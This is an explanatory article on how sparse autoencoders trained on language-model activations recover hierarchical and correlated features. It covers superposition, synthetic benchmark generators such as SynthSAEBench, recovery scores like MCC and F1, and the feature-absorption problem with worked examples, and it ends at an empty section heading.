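# Sparse autoencoders and the recovery of hierarchical and correlated features

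## What sparse autoencoders look for, and why dependent features are hard

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that interpretability researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can understand. Ideally each part stands for one property of the input, such as being in French, mentioning an animal, or being a line of computer code. The simplest justification for the method assumes that these properties occur independently, but in real text they don't. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, and texts that mention rain mention umbrellas more often than other texts do. Such dependence can lead an SAE to learn merged or incomplete versions of the properties.

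### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer of the model updates this list. The list at a given layer is called an activation vector, or activation. In Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,048 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space.

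Most work on SAEs assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the network represents each property as a direction in this space and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the input's properties, each multiplied by a strength. A property represented this way is called a feature, and it fires on an input when its strength there is above zero. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether activations add in this way in an image network. They added its activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activation for a picture of both. Over ten examples, the match was significantly better than their baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the raw pixels did not significantly beat the baseline (p ≈ 0.88).

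A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, and language surely has more properties than that. The network gets around this limit through superposition, which means using more directions than it has dimensions and letting them overlap slightly. For example, three features can share a flat plane if their directions are arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. When the first feature fires alone, the activation is its arrow. The inner product of the activation with that arrow is 1, and with each of the other two it is −1/2, so setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. When two features fire together, each reads at 1/2, half its true strength. When all three fire, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition works as long as few features fire at once. The overlap is also much smaller in high dimensions. The cosine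 between two directions is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular, and for two random directions in 2,048 dimensions it is typically about 0.02 in size.

### The autoencoder and its loss

Someone who has only the activations must work backwards to the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the SAE's two steps, encoding and decoding, as

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

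â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here a is the activation and f is a list of hidden units, called latents. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b_dec from the activation. It then takes the inner product of the result with each latent's encoder direction (a row of W_enc) and adds that latent's offset from b_enc. The function σ sets most of these values to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by the latent's decoder direction (a column of W_dec), sums the results and adds b_dec back to give the reconstruction, â. The decoder directions are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. If training goes as hoped, each atom points along one true feature, and its latent is nonzero exactly when that feature is present.

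Training adjusts all these numbers to lower a loss:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS + αL_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, S penalizes highly active codes, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Some versions add the last term, an auxiliary loss that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

SAEs differ mainly in how they impose sparsity. A standard L1 SAE uses the sum of the absolute values of the latents as S, so any nonzero latent increases the penalty. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because σ keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, with an average of k per input, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold.

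Sparse coding is older than language models. In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed that a code trained to describe patches of natural photographs with few active elements develops elements that respond to edges, much as cells in the visual cortex do. Klindt and colleagues recount how others later applied sparse coding to language. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues asked people to pick out an intruder among words that scored high on the same dimension of a word vector. Precision was 46% with ordinary vectors and 92% with sparse ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and Cunningham and colleagues trained the first SAEs on the activations of language models.

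None of the loss terms compares an atom with a true feature, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

### Four kinds of dependence

Suppose that two features A and B, with directions d_A and d_B, have strength 1 whenever they fire. The only possible activations are then 0, d_A, d_B and d_A + d_B, which are the corners of a parallelogram. If the features are independent, so that P(B given A) = P(B), and neither is very rare, all four corners occur often, and the two where a feature fires alone show which directions to learn. If the features are dependent, some corners occur less often or never.

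| Relation | Conditional probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (A is the parent, B the child) | P(A given B) = 1 and P(B given not A) = 0 | "animal" and "dog" |
| Mutually exclusive | P(B given A) = 0 | "dog" and "bird", of one creature |
| Positively correlated | P(B given A) > P(B), though each also fires alone | "rain" and "umbrella" |
| Negatively correlated | 0 < P(B given A) < P(B) | "snow" and "beach" |

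In a hierarchy where A is the parent of B, the corner d_B is empty because B never fires without A. Under mutual exclusion, the corner d_A + d_B is empty. Ordinary correlation leaves all four corners occupied but changes how often each occurs, sometimes by a lot. For example, if 10% of texts mention rain, 2% mention an umbrella, and 15% of the rain texts mention an umbrella, then three in four umbrella texts also mention rain, and the umbrella direction appears without the rain direction in only one text in 200. In the extreme case, where two features always fire together at the same strength, only 0 and their sum occur, and no method could determine from the activations that there were two features.

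Hierarchy and mutual exclusion can also occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that "dog" and "bird" are both children of "animal" but exclude each other, because no creature is both.

### Parent and child directions in language models

The dependence discussed so far concerns only when features fire. Their directions may also be related, and the main evidence on this comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied the last step of Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, where the model takes the inner product of its final activation with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The larger the product, the higher the token's probability of coming next. They represent each concept by a set of tokens. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every word for a mammal is also a word for an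 animal.

They then ask what a vector for "animal" ought to do. Adding it to the activation should make animal words likelier, but it should not change the odds between a mammal word and a bird word. If it did, it would represent some mixture of "animal" and "mammal". From this requirement they prove that, where such vectors exist, the parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's:

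ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal)

The vector for "mammal" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that narrows "animal" to "mammal". In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) write the same relation as "corgi" = "dog" + "corgi, given dog".

In a three-dimensional example, "animal" is the vector (1, 0, 0), and the refinements for dogs and birds are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Adding each refinement to "animal" gives (1, 1, 0) for "dog" and (1, 0, 1) for "bird". These two vectors are each at 45 degrees to "animal" and at 60 degrees to each other, even though the three original vectors are perpendicular to one another.

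To test the prediction, Park and colleagues took concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They whitened the token vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that the vocabulary spread equally in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each noun concept from 70% of its words and projected other words onto it. Measured in units of the vector's length, the projections were close to 1 for the concept's remaining words and close to 0 for random words. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to 0.

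Interventions supported the same conclusion. When Park and colleagues pushed Gemma's final activation from "plant" towards "animal", the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word rose by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of a reptile word against a mammal word changed by only −0.06 on average. The standard deviation across word pairs for the second figure was 1.2, so individual pairs did shift, but in both directions, and the shifts cancelled out in the average.

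Other researchers doubted that the geometry was related to meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports the same perpendicular pattern for categories of random objects, and even for a random, untrained matrix of token vectors. It argues that whitening pushes token vectors apart, and that almost all vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other anyway. It also reports that words for joy were unrelated to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to point the opposite way.

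The objection is partly right. High dimension alone doesn't explain the result, because the difference between two unrelated vectors is not perpendicular to either of them. For two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine is −0.71. When Park and colleagues replaced the parent with a random concept, the cosine moved far from 0. But when they shuffled the token vectors among the words, which destroys the meaning and keeps the word lists, the cosine stayed near 0, because the child's words are a subset of the parent's and that overlap is enough to produce the pattern. So they estimated each concept from its own independent sample of 70% of its words, and the pattern then disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. One of them also cited this control in a reply under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique.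 The evidence that the perpendicular pattern reflects meaning rests largely on this control. The paper's further claim, that sibling concepts form the corners of triangles and tetrahedra, is weaker evidence of meaning, since nonsense categories form these shapes too. The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which reports such shapes for groups of related languages using the same inner product.

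Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a simpler cause for this geometry. Words that are close together in WordNet's tree appear near each other in text more often. They built artificial word vectors from this fact alone, with co-occurrence falling exponentially with distance in the tree, and found that parents were nearly perpendicular to the child-minus-parent differences, as in Gemma. The pattern therefore need not come from any machinery for handling categories. An SAE has to deal with the geometry whatever its cause, but if they are right, dependence in the data and overlap between directions have a common source.

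It is less certain how far this holds in the layers where SAEs are usually applied. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that Park and colleagues' method covers only the final layer and only concepts that fit in a single token. Their own study examines the intermediate layers and, according to Nava and Wyart, shows that a linear map can predict the representation of a general concept from that of a specific one. This is good evidence of linear structure, but it does not show that refinements are perpendicular. An SAE's error is also measured on activations without this whitening, and directions that are perpendicular after whitening may not be perpendicular before it.

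### Two dictionaries for the same data

Park and colleagues argued that an SAE may have trouble telling apart the full vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" because they point in such similar directions, whereas "animal" and the refinements separate cleanly. Synthetic datasets commonly use the refinements. An input about a dog contains the "animal" direction plus a separate "dog" direction, and this added direction is the true child feature that a latent should match.

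SAEs trained on language models do not reliably arrive at such a division. As an SAE gets wider, one general latent is often replaced by several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a narrow SAE might have a single latent for dogs, while a wider one has separate latents for corgis and greyhounds. Muchane and colleagues attribute splitting to a conflict in the method, because accurate reconstruction requires more latents, but adding latents produces specialised ones that are of little general use. Splitting can be reasonable, since corgis are a valid category, but it is harmful when no latent for dogs in general remains.

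A loss that rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction may not reward finding the true features. In the earlier three-dimensional drawing, "animal" is (1, 0, 0). One dictionary holds "animal" and the two refinements, and another holds "animal" and the full vectors for "dog" and "bird". Both reconstruct every animal, dog and bird without error, but the sparsity term favors the full vectors because they describe a dog with one active latent instead of two. This causes feature absorption, in which the "animal" latent does not activate on dogs. When there are too few latents, the squared error also favors mixing correlated features into one latent, a failure called feature hedging.

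## How synthetic data with known features is made, and how recovery is scored

To find out whether an SAE has absorbed "animal" into "dog", an experimenter needs to know each feature's direction and the inputs on which it fires. Nobody knows either for a language model, so researchers use indirect tests, many of them in the SAEBench suite. One test, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier on a few latents to detect, for example, whether a text is in French. In another, one language model writes a description of each latent, and a second model uses the description to predict where the latent will fire.

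Such tests can miss severe damage. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B among its latents, so that nearly every latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the description score stayed at 0.790, because both tests depend only on when the latents fire, which the shuffle doesn't change. Three of the six tests detected the damage, but two of those failed other checks.

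Synthetic data avoids the problem because the true features are known in advance. The experimenter chooses the feature directions, uses a random rule to decide which features fire on each sample and how strongly, and adds up the firing features' directions, each scaled by its strength. The SAE trains only on these sums. Afterwards, the experimenter can compare its atoms and firings with the true ones. The same data can also be used to check SAE benchmarks. Chanin built a perfect SAE, whose atoms were 4,096 of the true directions and whose latents returned the true strengths. On one SAEBench test, which measures how well removing latents can strip a misleading cue from a classifier, this SAE ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones.

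### From independent features to trees and groups

In the simplest generator, every feature fires independently. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a guide to the software library SAELens, gives an example with 16 features in 32 dimensions, where each feature fires on 25% of samples. Since there are more dimensions than features, the directions can all be perpendicular. The software can also add a fixed offset to every activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a much more crowded version, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature fired with probability 0.00625, so 20 were active on average.

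Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead activated exactly 3 of 16 features on every sample, in 8 dimensions. Fixing the number of active features makes every pair of them slightly negatively correlated. A given feature is active with probability 3/16, or about 0.19, but if another feature is known to be active, the probability falls to 2/15, or about 0.13.

To create a hierarchy, the software also sets a child feature to zero wherever its parent is inactive. In the guide's example, feature 0 is the parent of features 1 and 2, and feature 1 is the parent of feature 3. The software samples each feature with probability 0.5 before applying this rule, so feature 0 fires on half of the samples, features 1 and 2 on a quarter, and feature 3 on an eighth. Without a correction, features deep in a tree fire much less often than their stated rates.

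Experimenters can create ordinary correlation by putting features into groups. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, divided 512 features in 256 dimensions into 12 groups. For each sample, their method picks one group at random, then picks K features from it and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. Features in the same group therefore tend to fire together, and features in different groups never do. However, the paper is inconsistent about what they ran. With K = 3 and one active group, each sample would have 3 active features, but the paper reports 36, which is 3 from each of the 12 groups. If every group was active in every sample, the grouping would create no positive correlation, so it is unclear how dependent the features in their data were.

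### One sample through SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combine hierarchy, exclusion and correlation in one generator. It first draws a number g_i for each feature from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The feature fires if this number exceeds a threshold:

τ_i = Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i)

Here p_i is the feature's firing probability, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the value that a standard normal draw falls below with that probability. If p_i = 0.05, then τ ≈ 1.645, because 5% of draws are larger than 1.645.

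This method uses normally distributed numbers because it's easy to draw ones that are correlated. If two features both have p = 0.05 and their numbers have a correlation of 0.5, each still fires on 5% of samples, but when one fires, the other also fires about 24% of the time.

A full table of correlations among 16,384 features would have about 268 million entries. The generator uses a cheaper formula:

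g = Fε + √δ ⊙ η

The vector ε holds a few random numbers that all the features share, and η holds one private random number per feature. Each row of F holds one feature's weights on the shared numbers, so features with similar rows tend to fire together. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and δ scales the private part so that each g_i still has variance 1. The length of ε is the rank of the correlation, and the typical size of the weights in F is its scale.

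Each firing feature then gets a strength, max(0, μ_i + σ_i ν_i), where μ_i is the feature's mean strength, σ_i is its spread and ν_i is a new standard normal draw. Three adjustments follow:

1. The generator sets a child to zero if its parent is silent.
2. If several mutually exclusive siblings are still active, it keeps one at random and sets the others to zero.
3. It multiplies the child's strength by its parent's strength divided by the parent's mean strength, so a strong "animal" comes with a strong "dog".

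The first two adjustments make children rarer, so the generator raises their sampling rates in advance. It divides a child's rate by its parent's rate and then multiplies by 1 plus the sum of the siblings' rates, each divided by the parent's rate. Suppose that "animal" should fire on 5% of samples and that its two children, "dog" and "bird", should fire on 1% each. The sampling rate for "dog" is then (0.01/0.05) × (1 + 0.01/0.05) = 0.24. One sample might go as follows, with mean strengths of 5 for "animal" and 4 for its children:

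| Step | "animal" | "dog" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended firing rate | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sampling rate | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Threshold τ | 1.645 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Number drawn | 1.80 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Strength drawn | 5.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| After parent gating | 5.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| After sibling exclusion | 5.5 | 3.8 | 0 |
| After scaling by the parent | 5.5 | 4.18 | 0 |

All three numbers exceed their thresholds, so "animal" is active and both children remain after gating. "Dog" is then chosen at random from the two. The strength of "animal" is 10% above its mean, which raises "dog" from 3.8 to 4.18. If the three directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and there is no offset, the SAE receives the activation (5.5, 4.18, 0). If the number for "animal" had been 1.60, the activation would have been zero, regardless of the numbers drawn for the children.

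The rate correction is approximate but works well here. If we ignore correlations, "dog" fires on about 1.06% of samples (0.05 × 0.24 × 0.88), where 0.88 is the chance that it remains active after competition with "bird".

### The standard configuration

The benchmark's standard model, SynthSAEBench-16k, has these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| True features | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 768 |
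| Hierarchy | 128 trees, 4 children per parent, 3 levels below the root |
| Features in the trees | 10,880 |
| Siblings | Always mutually exclusive |
| Firing rates | Power law with exponent 0.5, between 0.4 and 0.0005 |
| Mean strengths | From 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest |
| Correlation | Rank 25, scale 0.1 |
| Active features per sample (L0) | About 34 |
| Recommended SAE width | 4,096 |

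Each tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, so the 128 trees have 10,880 in total. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using an SAE much narrower than the true dictionary because they expect the same to be true of SAEs for language models.

Learning the 4,096 most frequent features is usually considered the best such an SAE could do. The generator fills the trees from the top down in order of frequency, so these are the 2,688 features in the top three levels of the trees and 1,408 of the 8,192 in the bottom level. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, they account for about 25 of the 34 features active on a typical sample, so even this ideal SAE would have no latent for about nine of the active features.

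Ordinary correlation is weak in this model. With rank 25 and scale 0.1, the numbers drawn for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. If two features each fire on 5% of samples, a positive correlation of 0.05 raises the chance that one fires when the other does to only about 6%. In the earlier example, rain raised the chance of an umbrella from 2% to 15%. The standard model therefore mainly tests hierarchy and superposition, and a good score on it is weaker evidence that a sparse autoencoder can recover strongly correlated features that aren't in a hierarchy.

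### What the generator assumes

Every feature in the model is a single direction, which may not be true of every concept in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they cannot know the right number of features, or the right amount of correlation, hierarchy and superposition. They measure superposition as the average of each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature. This is about 0.15 in the standard model, which they estimate is the value a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, though nobody knows whether Gemma has that many.

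The generator also chooses feature directions independently of when the features fire. It starts with random directions and runs a short optimization to push them apart, so "dog" is no closer to "animal" than to any other feature. This fits the convention that treats a child feature as a refinement of its parent. But if Nava and Wyart are right about co-occurrence, features that fire together in a language model may have related directions, which the generator does not reproduce.

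Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails where features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. The argument is reasonable about linearity, but the benchmark's guessed settings weaken it. If real features overlap less than the synthetic ones, an SAE could fail the benchmark and still do well on a language model.

A finding from one configuration needs checking in others, because conclusions can change with the settings. Chanin took the test that had underrated the perfect SAE and measured how closely its ranking of trained SAEs agreed with their true quality. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agreement was 0.65 in the standard model, 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. These values are rough, since each variant had only five trained SAEs.

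### Scores for reconstruction and direction

The most common score, explained variance, doesn't require known features:

explained variance = 1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − E[a]‖²

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average activation. It can be fairly high even when the SAE recovers almost none of the features. Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on their 3,200 independent features, with the correct width and L0. It explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 features had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. The features were learnable, since a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them from the same data. With 3,200 atoms in only 100 dimensions, many wrong combinations of 20 atoms presumably come close to a given activation.

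The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, compares directions. Song and colleagues define it as

MCC = (1/n) max_M Σ_(i,j)∈M |cos(d_i, w_j)|

Here d_i is a true direction, w_j is an atom, and n is the smaller of the number of features and the number of atoms. M is a one-to-one matching of n features with n atoms. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the matching with the highest total. Because the matching is one-to-one, two atoms that both point along "animal" can't both be matched to that feature.

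An MCC is hard to interpret without the number of dimensions, because random atoms also score above zero, and they score higher in fewer dimensions. In the test by Song and colleagues with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 16 random atoms would score about 0.6 by a rough calculation. The reported 0.63 for a standard SAE is therefore close to chance, while the 0.97 for a TopK SAE is far above it. In SynthSAEBench-16k, random atoms would score about 0.15.

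MCC also does not penalize surplus atoms or missing features, because it averages over the smaller of the two sets. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features, the MCC with the true features was 0.95, but the MCC between dictionaries from two separate training runs was 0.77. The surplus atoms differed between runs. When there are fewer latents than features, MCC can still be perfect. On SynthSAEBench-16k, the perfect SAE with 4,096 latents has an MCC of 1, although 12,288 features have no latent.

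Because the formula takes an absolute value, an atom pointing in exactly the opposite direction to a feature counts as a perfect match. That makes sense for Song and colleagues' data, where strengths can be negative, but strengths in SynthSAEBench are never negative. MCC also doesn't measure the encoder, so shuffling the decoder directions among the latents leaves the score unchanged even though it ruins the SAE.

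Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, which is the number of different true features that are closest to at least one atom, divided by the number of atoms. Uniqueness is low when many atoms share the same closest feature. A high score is weak evidence of recovery, because the closest feature counts however far it is from the atom. If each of 4,096 random atoms were closest to an arbitrary one of the 16,384 features, uniqueness would already be about 0.88. They report 0.90 for a standard L1 SAE whose MCC was only 0.60.

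A stricter test passes an SAE only if every true feature has its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95, or an angle of at most about 18 degrees. Good scores on other features can't make up for a badly learned one, as they can in an average. But the test doesn't distinguish an SAE that misses one feature in a thousand from one that misses them all, and an SAE with fewer latents than features can't pass. The test therefore suits small models with a latent for every feature. Like MCC, it doesn't check when the latents fire.

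### Scores for firing, and a merged latent

To score firing, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to its atom. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent is active. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The benchmark averages F1 over latents, so a feature that no latent matches doesn't lower the score.

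Any value above zero counts as firing, so a weak false activation lowers precision as much as a strong one. This makes F1 sensitive to the number of active latents (L0). Chanin found that raising L0 steadily lowered F1 in four of five architectures, while MCC rose gently or levelled off. An SAE can have nearly correct directions and still fire on many inputs where the feature is absent.

A two-feature example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose "animal" fires on 10% of samples and "dog" on 9%, always together with "animal". The two features have perpendicular directions, and each has strength 1 when it fires. One SAE has a single merged latent, which points halfway between the two directions and fires whenever there is an animal. Another SAE has two latents. One points along "animal" but fires only on animals that aren't dogs, and the other points halfway between the two directions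 and fires only on dogs.

| Score | One merged latent | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| MCC | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mean F1 | 0.95 or 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Every feature matched at 0.95 | No | No |

The merged latent is 45 degrees from both features, so its MCC is 0.71. But it fires on every dog, and 90% of its firings are on dogs, so its F1 for "dog" is 0.95. Its F1 for "animal" is 1. In the second SAE, the "animal" latent has the right direction and perfect precision, but it fires on only a tenth of animals, so its F1 is 0.18. The other latent detects dogs perfectly, for an F1 of 1, so the two average 0.59. The merged latent therefore scores higher on F1, while the second SAE scores higher on MCC and explained variance.

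## How the sparsity penalty merges a parent feature into its child

The last example showed that an SAE can reconstruct every animal without error even though its "animal" latent doesn't activate on any dog. The sparsity penalty pushes training towards dictionaries like this, and a case with only two features shows how.

### The cost of two features

Let p be the direction of the parent, "animal", and c the direction that "dog" adds to it. These are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when it fires. Because c never fires without p, the only possible activations are 0, p and p + c. We can compare the true dictionary, {p, c}, with a merged dictionary, {p, (p + c)/√2}. We divide by √2 to give the merged atom length 1, because SAE training usually holds atoms at a fixed length. Otherwise, training could lower the L1 penalty just by making the atoms longer and the latents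 smaller.

| Activation | Latents with {p, c} | Latents with {p, (p + c)/√2} |
|---|---|---|
| p (an animal, not a dog) | 1 and 0: L1 = 1, L0 = 1 | 1 and 0: L1 = 1, L0 = 1 |
| p + c (a dog) | 1 and 1: L1 = 2, L0 = 2 | 0 and √2: L1 = √2, L0 = 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the merged dictionary uses a single latent on dogs, which lowers L1 by 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Any positive penalty weight λ therefore favors merging, however rare dogs are.

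No other dictionary of length-1 atoms can reconstruct these activations with a lower L1 than the merged dictionary. A sum of vectors is never longer than their combined length, so the latents on any input must sum to at least the length of the activation. That length is 1 for p and √2 for p + c, and the merged dictionary reaches both minimums because it has an atom in the direction of each possible activation.

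An encoder can produce this code with one inner product per latent and a cutoff at zero. The parent's latent uses the encoder direction p − c:

(p − c) · p = 1

(p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

The merged latent has encoder direction √2c, which gives 0 on p and √2 on p + c. The parent latent's decoder direction is still exactly p, but its encoder now detects "animal and not dog", so it doesn't fire when the child feature is present.

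Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) proved in *A is for Absorption* that the loss also falls steadily from the true dictionary to the merged one. They give the parent's latent the encoder direction p − δc and the child's latent the atom c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is exact for every δ. On a dog, the latents are 1 − δ and 1, so their sum is 2 − δ and the penalty falls as δ increases. Their child's atom grows longer as δ increases, which exaggerates the drop. If we hold its length at 1, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to √2. By contrast, L0 stays at 2 until δ reaches 1.

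That proof compares only dictionaries along one path. A more general result comes from MAIS, Lionel Levine's research agenda on the geometry of superposition. According to Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Levine proves that for two nested features the merged dictionary is the global optimum of the exact sparse-coding objective, which has no encoder and gives each input the best possible code for the dictionary. Training may not find this optimum. Plascencia's own SAEs, trained on 256 features, neither merged the nested pairs nor recovered the full dictionary.

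### Absorption in a four-feature model

Chanin and colleagues tested the prediction with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1. Feature 0 fired on 25% of samples and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million samples, using an L1 penalty weight of only 0.00003.

When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then allowed feature 1 to fire only when feature 0 did, keeping its overall firing rate at 5%. The SAE now learned the merged dictionary, in which one latent had feature 0 as its atom but did not activate when feature 1 fired, and another had the sum of features 0 and 1 as its atom. It still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

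This SAE would still score well, with an explained variance of essentially 1 and an MCC of about 0.93. The parent's latent fires on 20% of samples instead of 25%, which gives it an F1 of 0.89.

Independent features don't merge because the child sometimes fires without the parent. The merged dictionary can't represent c alone, since c equals √2 times the merged atom minus p, and latents can't be negative. Its best approximation leaves half of c's squared length unexplained. With a penalty weight of 0.00003, that error far outweighs any reduction in the penalty on samples where both features fire.

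Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on 12 features, where the parent fired on 40% of samples, the child on 60% of those, and the other ten features on 15% each. The SAE again merged the parent into the child. At these rates, an average of 2.14 features are active per sample, slightly more than the budget of 2, while the merged dictionary needs an average of only 1.90 latents. Only the merged dictionary could therefore reconstruct every sample within the budget. The experiment didn't test a budget large enough for the true features, where merging would no longer improve the reconstruction.

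### Varying strengths and imperfect nesting

Real features probably don't always fire at the same strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 and kept the child's fixed, the parent's latent no longer went completely silent on every sample with the child:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
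| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

This is called partial absorption. A merged atom contains the parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't follow changes in the parent's strength. In this SAE, the child's latent appears to have supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction whenever it fired, and the parent's latent made up the difference. When the parent's strength was 0.90, the difference was 0.12. At 0.75, there was nothing left to add, so the parent's latent did not fire.

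A similar compromise occurs when the child can fire without its parent. In another run, all strengths were 1 and the parent was active 95% of the time that the child fired. When both features fired, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1.00, so about a third of the parent's direction came from the child's latent. The parent's latent still fired when it should have, so checking only whether its activation was above zero would not have revealed the error.

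A rough calculation shows what sets the amount. Suppose that the child's atom is c plus a small amount δ of p. Each sample with both features then saves about λδ in penalty, and each sample with the child alone adds about δ² of squared error. The total loss is lowest near

δ = λ × P(both) / (2 × P(child alone))

When the parent is also active in 95% of the child's firings, this is 9.5λ. Absorption therefore increases as the penalty grows and as the child fires less often without the parent. In a strict hierarchy, the child never fires without the parent, so nothing limits absorption. Strong correlation can cause some absorption even without a strict hierarchy.

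### Tying the encoder to the decoder

The merged solution requires different encoder and decoder directions, because the parent's latent reads along p − c but writes along p. An SAE with tied weights uses the same direction for both, so it cannot represent this solution. If the latent writes along p, it must also read along p, which gives the same value for dogs, p · (p + c) = 1, as for other animals, p · p = 1. Any offset that turns the latent off on dogs therefore also turns it off on every other animal.

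*Broken Latents*, a follow-up to *A is for Absorption* from the same group, reports that tied weights removed absorption in the four-feature model. With four independent features and eight latents, an ordinary SAE learned an extra latent for features 0 and 1 together, and their separate latents did not fire on those samples. A tied SAE recovered the four features and left the other latents inactive. It also recovered a parent with two children when it had more latents than features.

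The drawback of a tied SAE comes from superposition. If two true features have a cosine of 0.1, a latent that reads along the first will pick up 0.1 of the second. An ordinary encoder can tilt its reading direction to cancel this while keeping the atom correct, but a tied SAE has to tilt the atom too, which moves it away from the true feature. *Broken Latents* describes this as a built-in bias towards perpendicular latents, and suggests that the same bias protects tied SAEs from absorption. The protection is strongest where features are perpendicular, but the features in a language model can't all be perpendicular to each other.

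Tied weights also fail when there are fewer latents than features. *Broken Latents* tested this with 20 perpendicular features and 5 latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered the five that contributed most to the squared error. But when two of those five could fire only if a weaker parent feature also fired, and the parent had no latent of its own, both of their atoms included part of the parent's direction. Each atom also included a negative component of the other child's direction, probably to avoid adding too much of the parent when both children fired.

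The damaged latents had several peaks in their distribution of values. Each fired strongly when its main feature was present and weakly when only the parent was. Adding a loss term that pushed each atom to be perpendicular to the inputs on which its latent fired weakly restored the true features in the five-latent test. However, when the common parent was one of the strongest features, the same loss term left it without any latent.

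Neither fix has carried over well to language models. Tied JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed absorption or something like it, and the researchers struggled to make the extra loss work there. They suspect the peaks in real latents overlap too much to separate.

### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

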